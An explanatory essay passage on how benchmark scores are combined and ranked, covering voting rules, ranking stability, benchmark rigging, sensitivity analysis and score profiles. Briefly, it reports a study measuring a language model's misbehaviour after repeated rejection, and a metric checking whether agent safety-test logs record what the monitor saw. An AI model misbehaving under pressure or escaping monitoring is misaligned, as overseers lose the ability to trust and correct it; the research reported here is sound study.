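Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *VOTE'N'RANK*, applied eight voting rules to existing leaderboards, including GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tasks. Besides the Borda count, the rules include:

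- *Plurality*, which counts the tasks on which a system comes first.
- *Dowdall*, which gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on.
- *Copeland*, which counts how many other systems a system beats head to head and subtracts the number that beat it.

The next table compares these rules with the mean on GLUE, which had 30 systems. For the last column, the researchers started with two random systems, added the others one at a time and counted how often an addition changed the order. The figures are averages over 50 trials.

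| Rule | Top seven shared with the mean | Bottom seven shared with the mean | Order changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | – | – | 0 |
| Copeland | 6 | 7 | 2.8 |
| Plurality | 6 | 1 | 5.3 |
| Borda | 7 | 7 | 8.0 |
| Dowdall | 6 | 7 | 9.1 |

Plurality disagrees with the mean about the worst systems mainly because it hardly distinguishes them. Most systems never came first, and 25 of the 30 tied with at least one other. A system can therefore tie with one that beats it on every task, which conflicts with dominance.

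On GLUE, the human baseline changed rank the most. It was 15th by the mean but second under plurality and Dowdall, because people did best on several tasks. Whether AI systems had overtaken people on GLUE therefore depended partly on the ranking rule. By the paper's count, two of the eight voting rules produced a different winner from the averages on GLUE, and seven did on SuperGLUE, which had no Condorcet winner.

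Rofin and colleagues also report low correlations between the full rankings, but at least one of these figures must be wrong. For Borda and the mean on SuperGLUE, they report a correlation of 0.24, where the correlation is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Both methods had the same top five and the same bottom seven of 22 systems, so they must put at least 155 of the 231 pairs in the same order, which makes the correlation at least 0.34.

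They acknowledge that nobody knows the correct ranking, so these comparisons show that the rules differ but not which one is wrong.

### Rankings that ignore the user's priorities

In another experiment, Rofin and colleagues ranked seven models for an imagined user who gives performance a weight of 0.4, and efficiency and fairness 0.3 each. DeBERTa and RoBERTa came first and second by average performance, but fifth and sixth by a weighted Borda count. DistilBERT, a smaller and faster model, rose from sixth to first. A ranking by performance would be badly wrong for this user, mainly because it leaves out two outcomes the user cares about. A weighted mean of all three outcomes could also have changed the order.

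A single ranking can also fail many users when their priorities differ. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) describes six models and two groups of users with opposing preferences. If everyone tries only the top three models overall, the smaller group, 40% of users, sees only models it dislikes. Moving one of that group's favourites into the top three would help them, but the top three would no longer be the models with the highest overall scores.

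### Diversity against stability

Benchmark builders often add varied tasks to make a ranking more representative. Zhang and Hardt (2024) found in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* that this also makes the ranking easier to disturb. They measured diversity on a scale from 0, where every task ranks the models identically, to 1, where the rankings look random.

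For seven benchmarks that average scores, they measured stability by imagining that someone had replaced some of the correct answers with random ones. This doesn't change the expected order of the models on any single task. They then searched for the amounts of random answers on each task that would most disturb the overall ranking. These are results for three of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models that changed order | Largest move, as a share of the ranking's length |
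|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |

Diversity correlated at 0.96 with the share of pairs that changed order and at 0.77 with the largest move. On GLUE, most pairs kept their order even though one model moved a long way in the ranking.

The test amounts to changing the tasks' weights. If a fraction α of a task's answers remain correct, the differences between models' scores on that task shrink to α times their original size, which has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying the task's weight by α. Zhang and Hardt let α fall as low as 0.01 in some cases, so one task could count 100 times as much as another. Few benchmark builders would choose such weights, but even with α at 0.5 or more, 13% of pairs of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard could change order, and one model could move by 45% of the ranking's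 length.

They also tested 11 benchmarks that rank models by mean win rate. They kept the top fifth of the models and searched for weaker models whose addition would most change the order. In more than half of the benchmarks, a model could move by at least half the length of the shortened ranking. For seven of the benchmarks, half the length is only about two places, because they have 26 models each and the top fifth is about five. The correlations with diversity were also weaker, at 0.61 and 0.50.

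None of this shows that varied tasks make a ranking wrong. A benchmark that repeated one task many times would give a stable ranking but leave out most of what users care about.

### How many tasks it takes to rig a ranking

A developer can also change the order deliberately by training a model on the test questions. The model's high rank would then probably not survive a later test with new questions. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to put a chosen model first. They assumed that training on a task raises the model's score on it to 100% and changes nothing else. They did this for every model on two benchmarks and report the median number of tasks:

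| Ranking rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 | 13 |
| Median | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

The mean is easier to rig because a large gain on one task makes up for small deficits on many others. Suppose a model averages 50% over 57 tasks and the leader averages 65%. The model needs 57 × 15, or 855, more points to catch up. If it scores 40% on its weakest tasks, and training on each of them raises that score to 100%, it gains 60 points per task, so 15 tasks are enough.

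Under the mean win rate, raising a task score from 40% to 100% counts no more than narrowly passing every rival on that task. Suppose a model wins half of its comparisons with 21 others and the leader wins 95%. Summed over 57 tasks, their win rates differ by 57 × 0.45, or about 25.7. Taking first place on a typical task adds 0.5 to the model's total and subtracts about 0.05 from the leader's, so the developer would need to take first place on about 47 tasks to catch the leader.

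These medians describe a typical model, which starts well behind the leader. Strong models need less training to rank first. On MMLU, training on five subjects or fewer would be enough for three of the 22 models (14%), including the current leader, to each rank first by mean score. Only the current leader (5%) would rank first by mean win rate.

The calculation favours the developer, since leaked questions rarely produce a perfect score and may harm other abilities. It also covers only training on test questions, which is a hard way to rig the mean win rate. A developer may still be able to change the order by win rate by entering a weaker copy of a model, as in the example with A, B and C, but this wouldn't change the order by mean score. HELM's developers moved from the mean win rate to the mean score for a new leaderboard in 2025, partly because win rates depend on which other models are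 present.

### When the rules agree

In many benchmarks, the choice of rule hardly matters. If every task puts the entries in the same order, the mean, the mean win rate and pairwise majority all give that order. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) compared three ways of combining language models' pairwise judgements and found that all three were almost equally accurate, and that the quality of the judgements mattered much more than the method.

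*DashArena* (2026), which compares eight models at building data dashboards, also found the same order under three rules. One was the mean win rate. Another was the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each entry a strength s and estimates the chance that entry i beats entry j as

sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

But this agreement is weak evidence, because the two rules must agree if every pair meets equally often. The strengths are fitted so that each entry's expected wins equal its actual wins, and a stronger entry has more expected wins against the same opponents. *DashArena* compared nearly every pair of its eight models on every task, using 3,325 of the 3,360 possible comparisons (28 pairs on 120 tasks).

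The guarantee no longer holds when entries face different opponents. An entry that wins 80% of its comparisons against weak rivals may be worse than one that wins 50% against strong rivals. Unlike a plain win rate, the Bradley–Terry model accounts for the strength of opponents. In *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026), one algorithm ranked four places lower by its total than under the Bradley–Terry model, and another ranked three places higher by both its total and its mean. The paper treats its Bradley–Terry rankings as more reliable, but these differences can't show that they are without a later test or a known true order to compare them with.

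Agreement between rules based on scores and rules based on order also varies. Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues (2024), in *ONEBENCH to Test Them All*, compared the mean score with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings of several entries. The share of pairs in a different order follows from the correlations they report:

| Benchmark | Correlation | Pairs in a different order |
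|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.99 | 0.5% |
| HELM | 0.88 | 6% |
| VHELM (images and text) | 0.80 | 10% |
| LMMs-Eval (images and text) | 0.64 | 18% |

On the Open LLM Leaderboard, Elo ratings had a correlation of only 0.21 with the mean score. This may be partly because Elo usually updates ratings after each comparison, so the order of the comparisons can affect the result.

Entries with close scores are the hardest to rank, even when the rules agree. In *DashArena*, giving each topic equal weight swapped only two models, whose intervals already overlapped. Rankings from random sets of 25 tasks had an average correlation of 0.81 with the full ranking, so two or three of the 28 pairs of models changed order on average. With 100 tasks, the correlation was 0.945 and the top model never changed, though each set included most of the 120 tasks used for the full ranking.

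Ranking rules that put very different models in the same order may still order two versions of one model differently, such as versions with and without a safety filter.

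## Testing a summary score and choosing what to report

A builder can check how far a result depends on the summary rule before publishing it. The check has five steps, each with something to write down at the end:

1. Fix the outcomes and the decision in advance. The output is a dated plan that lists every outcome, names the main one and states what choice the results will settle.
2. Look for dominance. The output is a shortlist of interventions that could still be best.
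3. Compute the smallest difference the test can detect, for each outcome and for the score.
4. Vary the weights and the rules. The output is the range of weights for which each intervention wins.
5. Decide what to publish beside the score, or instead of it.

Suppose a company wants to install one of four safety filters. Its plan lists two outcomes, with higher values better on both:

| Filter | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
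|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 54% |
| B | 70% | 60% |
| C | 74% | 55% |
| D | 68% | 58% |

### Dominance and detectable differences

B dominates D, so the company can drop D without choosing any weights. No filter dominates C, but C still can't come first under a weighted average. The point halfway between A and B, at 75% and 57%, beats C on both outcomes. That point's score is the average of A's and B's scores, so at least one of them must score higher than C, and the company only has to choose between A and B.

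Noise can hide dominance. If one intervention is truly better on each of ten outcomes by one standard error of the difference, and the errors are independent, it will measure better on all ten only about 18% of the time. In its plan, the company can set a margin for each outcome and ignore any shortfall smaller than that. Dominance also covers only the listed outcomes, so if B turns out to be much slower than D, the company has to reconsider D.

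Suppose the company tests each filter on a separate sample of 400 harmful and 400 harmless requests. By the sample-size formula used earlier, it has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between A and B of about 8.5 points on harmful requests, 9.8 points on harmless ones or 6.5 points on their equally weighted average. Only A's 10-point lead on harmful requests is large enough to give the company at least that chance of detecting it. B's 6-point lead on harmless requests and A's 2-point lead on the average (67 to 65) are too small. An 80% chance of detecting the 2-point lead would require about 4,200 requests of each kind per filter.

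That calculation covers only chance variation in the sample. If a language model grades the answers, its verdicts can also vary between runs. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' fixed answers to 500 prompts and ran the same comparison three times in one day. The overall score stayed between 52.8 and 54.0, but on average 21.2% of prompts changed between a win, a tie and a loss from one run to another. Most of these changes cancelled out in the average. On a leaderboard of 28 models, the three runs placed the same model 11th, 7th and 11th. Rerunning a test unchanged is therefore an easy way to learn which differences are too small to interpret.

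### What a weight test can tell you

A is 10 points better than B on harmful requests and 6 points worse on harmless ones. If harmful requests have weight w, A's lead is

10w − 6(1 − w) = 16w − 6

so A wins when w exceeds 6/16, or 0.375. That is 62.5% of the possible weights.

Filter A scores higher than filter B for 62.5% of the possible weights, but that isn't the probability that A is better, because nobody draws the weight at random. If the company gives harmful requests a weight of 0.3, B is the better filter for it.

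The share also changes with the units. If the company reports harmless requests answered out of 200 instead of 100, B's lead becomes 12, A wins when w exceeds 12/22, and A's share of the weights drops to 45.5%, although the filters are the same. A percentage would be meaningful if it counted people instead of weights. For example, if a survey found that 80% of the company's customers prefer weights above 0.375, A would suit 80% of them.

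The threshold is more useful than the share because the company can debate it directly. A is the better choice if refusing one more harmful request per 100 is worth more than answering 0.6 more harmless requests per 100. But the threshold comes from noisy measurements. With 400 requests of each kind, it would rise from 0.375 to about 0.58 if both differences were one standard error less favourable to A.

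The rule matters too. These are the two filters' scores with equal weights:

| Rule | A | B | A wins if the weight on harmful requests exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 67.0 | 65.0 | 0.375 |
| Geometric mean | 65.7 | 64.8 | 0.44 |
| Harmonic mean | 64.5 | 64.6 | 0.51 |
| Minimum | 54 | 60 | never |

### Specification curves

With more choices to vary, a table like this soon becomes too long. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) proposed a way to handle hundreds of specifications, each of which is one complete set of analysis choices. The researcher lists every specification that fits the theory, is statistically valid and doesn't merely repeat another. The researcher then runs them all and plots the results from lowest to highest, marking the choices behind each one. The final step is to test whether the whole set of results could be due to chance.

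Simonsohn and colleagues' main example is a study reporting that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Its critics had published four letters, each proposing different analysis choices. The team identified 1,728 reasonable specifications, with estimates ranging from 1 fewer death to 12 more. Most estimates showed more deaths for feminine names, as predicted, but only 37 of those were statistically significant. If names had no effect and every test were valid, about 43 specifications would give a significant result in that direction on average.

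The 1,728 specifications use the same data, so they don't count as separate experiments. In the final step, the researchers shuffle the names among the hurricanes, rerun every specification, and repeat this many times. This shows what the curve looks like when the names have no effect.

The same method works for benchmarks. Gringras used 18 specifications in the study of scaffolds, combining three choices of benchmarks, three choices of models and two ways to treat unreadable answers. Yorke's experiment also varied the instructions to the judge, which gave eight setups. GPT-4.1 mini averaged 53.0 to 53.9 against its rival in the four setups where the judge explained its reasoning first, but 49.4 to 49.9, just below the 50 that marks a tie, in the four where the judge gave only a verdict. So the model's lead depended on whether the judge was told to explain its reasoning first, and the other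 two choices hardly affected it.

Like the share of weights, the share of specifications that favour an intervention is not a probability, because adding ten near-copies of one specification changes it. *IPMAN* (2026) reports that scholars tend to prefer reading such results one specification at a time rather than interpreting the spread of estimates, and argues that the usual charts make this difficult.

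### Global sensitivity analysis

A specification curve shows how much the result varies. *Global sensitivity analysis* changes all the choices together and divides the variation among them. Here is A's lead over B under two weights and two rules:

| | Weight on harmful requests 0.4 | Weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Harmonic mean | −1.6 | 1.5 |

The variance of these four leads is about 3.5. Averaged over the two rules, the lead is −0.6 with the lower weight and 2.5 with the higher one, and these two averages have a variance of 2.4. The weight therefore explains about 70% of the variation, and by the same calculation the rule explains about 30%. These percentages depend on the range of choices the company considers. If it considered only weights between 0.49 and 0.51, the rule would explain nearly all the variation.

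The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tests the Global Innovation Index in a similar way. The index ranks 139 economies by averaging 78 indicators in seven groups. In *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index*, Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues (2025) recalculated the index 5,000 times. Each time, they randomly chose the weights for the groups, whether to average or multiply the groups, and how to handle missing data.

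The middle 90% of simulated ranks covered fewer than 10 places for 85 economies and more than 20 for seven. Brunei, ranked 88th in the index, had a range of 33 places. The auditors advise readers not to take such ranks at face value.

They then held the weights fixed to see which other choice mattered most. Only Botswana moved more than 20 places in the overall index, when they changed the averaging rule and the treatment of missing data together. Someone who changed one choice at a time could have missed this.

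The width of the ranges depends partly on what the auditors chose to vary. They kept the indicators and the normalization method fixed, so the rankings could depend on method more than the ranges show. Even so, the audits have improved the index. In editions up to 2016, more than 40 economies had ranges wider than 20 places. The auditors credit the improvement to a stricter rule on missing data, which changing the weights could not have replaced.

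### A full profile with no combined score

Some researchers skip the summary altogether. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, studied states in a language model that affect its behaviour somewhat as moods affect people's, whether or not the model feels anything. They repeatedly told Google's Gemma 3 27B that its answers were wrong, then took five kinds of measurement:

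- another model's rating of the frustration in its replies
- its position on a "welfare axis" in its internal activations
- readings from probes trained to detect frustration and desperation
- its own answers to a questionnaire about mood
- its ability to correct errors in mathematical reasoning.

The researchers reported all five measures separately. The measures of distress rose, but they peaked in different situations. Rated frustration peaked when the researchers rejected answers to ordinary requests. It rose least, by 0.58 on a 10-point scale, in conversations with a user in crisis, where the desperation probe peaked. An average would have shown a general rise in distress and hidden this difference.

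The separate results matter most for the treatments. The researchers trained versions of the model in several ways to reduce frustration. These are the changes from the original model, in percentage points:

| Training | Errors repaired | Misbehaviour after repeated rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Calmly narrated solutions, with practice at finding errors | +3.3 to +5.5 | −18.5 |
| Calmly narrated solutions only | −2.0 to −3.2 | −11.7 |
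| A joyful persona | −5.2 | −29.2 |
| Documents that present failure positively | −22.7 | −39.1 |

Adding the two benefits with equal weight gives the joyful persona 24 points and the first method 22 to 24, even though one damages the model's ability to correct errors and the other improves it. The evidence comes from one model, and the last two rows each come from a single training run, so the exact order may not replicate.

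### A profile headed by its minimum

*Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) reports a profile of scores and uses the lowest as its headline number. The metric measures whether the records of a safety test are complete enough to reconstruct the decision that a safety claim depends on. It scores eight properties, including what the AI agent did, what permission it had and what its monitor could see. Each score is the fraction of the required records that the test kept.

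The headline score is the lowest score among the properties that the claim needs. If seven of the eight properties are complete and one is entirely missing, the mean is 0.875 but the minimum is 0. Solozobov uses the minimum because one missing field can make a whole class of rules impossible to check, however much else the log contains. The mean may appear only with the full list of scores. The minimum should also appear with that list, because two sets of records with a minimum of 0 may have very different gaps.

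The released software doesn't yet follow this design. It scores 12 fields and combines them much as a mean would. Four sets of records scored between 0.458 and 0.833. If the fields count equally, a set could score 0.833 with two of the 12 fields missing entirely, which is the weakness that taking the minimum was supposed to remove.

### Releasing every answer

A profile still contains averages, so Burnell and colleagues urged researchers in 2023 to publish the result for each question, which lets readers calculate other averages themselves. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 questions.

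One analysis of the archive covered a test of simple deduction in which the answer is always an animal. The questions fell into three clusters according to how models answered them. In one cluster every correct answer was "sheep", and in another nearly all were "wolf". Part of a model's score therefore seems to reflect which animal it tends to name, not how well it reasons. Neither the total score nor a profile with one entry for deduction can show this.

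Publishing questions creates a risk that future models will train on them. The paper argues that openness also helps developers filter those questions out and helps outsiders catch developers who don't, and it allows for delayed release or restricted access where necessary. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation department, warns that only withholding a large proportion of a test will reduce the risk substantially, because developers can generate new training questions from the ones they have seen. The two positions are compatible if evaluators publish answers to retired questions and keep current questions private.

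### Tracing a score, and shrinking a benchmark

Readers also need to know which test a score came from. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) attaches every score to a path with five levels: a benchmark family, a composite of several benchmarks, a single benchmark, a part of that benchmark, and the metric. In the paper's example, GPT-5 is reported to score 0.994 on "MATH", and the path shows that this is accuracy on the advanced questions of MATH-500, as published by Artificial Analysis.

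Their audit of about 102,000 published results suggests that such paths are needed. In 96.5% of cases, at least one setting needed to reproduce the result was missing. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where results could be grouped because several organizations had reported the same metric, the figures differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of groups.

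The parts of a score can also become unreliable when developers shorten a benchmark to save money. They usually keep the questions that best reproduce one number. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HoloCosm*, tested this on 15 benchmark setups with 85 metrics in total. They kept a fifth of the questions and measured the error on each metric as a fraction of the standard deviation between models:

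| How the researchers chose the questions | Average error per metric |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.365 |
| An earlier method (AnchorPoints), to preserve the average of the metrics | 0.611 |
| HoloCosm's method, to preserve the average | 0.282 |
| HoloCosm's method, to preserve every metric | 0.236 |

HoloCosm's method has an extra advantage because it corrects its estimates using six models that have already taken the full test. With the same correction, random questions had an error of 0.281, so choosing questions to preserve the average preserved the separate metrics no better than choosing them at random. On five of the setups, the researchers also used the benchmark's own overall score as the target. Four earlier methods then had errors between 0.27 and 0.38, compared with 0.17 for random questions.

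### Objections to publishing a profile

A developer who publishes ten outcomes can put the most flattering one in the headline. The usual remedy is to name the main outcome beforehand, as Jhaveri and colleagues did with rated frustration. They admit that they began collecting the final data before settling the rating instructions, but say they didn't adjust anything to fit those data. A single score doesn't remove the temptation, because someone who prefers filter A can choose equal weights and someone who prefers B can choose a weight of 0.3. AI makes such searches easy. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) found that AI agents given the same data and hypothesis produced many defensible analyses with different conclusions. It recommends publishing a specification curve and the exact prompts alongside any analysis by AI. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest that researchers could also commit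 to the whole curve in advance.

Testing more outcomes also produces more false alarms. Corrections such as Holm's method control them but require more cases. Testing five outcomes at a 1% limit each takes about 49% more cases than testing one at 5%, for the same chance of detecting a given effect. Fewer cases are needed if only the main outcome is formally tested and the others are published as estimates with intervals. A combined score also avoids the need for extra cases, but it doesn't show which outcome changed.

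Readers given too many numbers may ignore all of them, which is a reason to publish results in layers. Reuel and colleagues offer researchers and policymakers separate views of the same data, and let both trace a headline figure to the metric behind it. ISED likewise suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for developers. For the filters, the top layer could be two percentages and the exchange rate at which the choice changes.

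Finally, someone still has to choose a filter after reading a profile. A weighted score requires the same judgement, but whoever set the weights has already made it. Publishing the threshold of 0.6 harmless requests per harmful one lets each buyer decide only whether its own exchange rate is above or below that. A company that can't agree on an exact rate may still agree that it is above 0.6, and then it can install A.

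### When one score is enough

A single score is enough to choose an intervention when one dominates the others or wins under every weight and rule that the people affected would accept. It is also enough when the outcomes share a unit the user cares about and their sum answers the user's question, as with the total running time of a fixed set of programs.

A single score loses little information when the outcomes it combines produce similar rankings. Lin and colleagues found such agreement on DeepResearch Bench, which grades research reports on four qualities and gives an overall score. The rank correlations between these five measures ranged from 0.92 to 0.99. Questions chosen to preserve the ranking on any one measure also preserved the rankings on the others, with average correlations of at least 0.97. A new training method could still raise one quality while lowering another.

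Yorke concludes that a judge whose verdicts often change between runs can still be reliable enough to compare two models overall. But the same judge would be a poor choice for deciding which individual answers need a safety review, because it would change its verdict on about a fifth of them on a second run.
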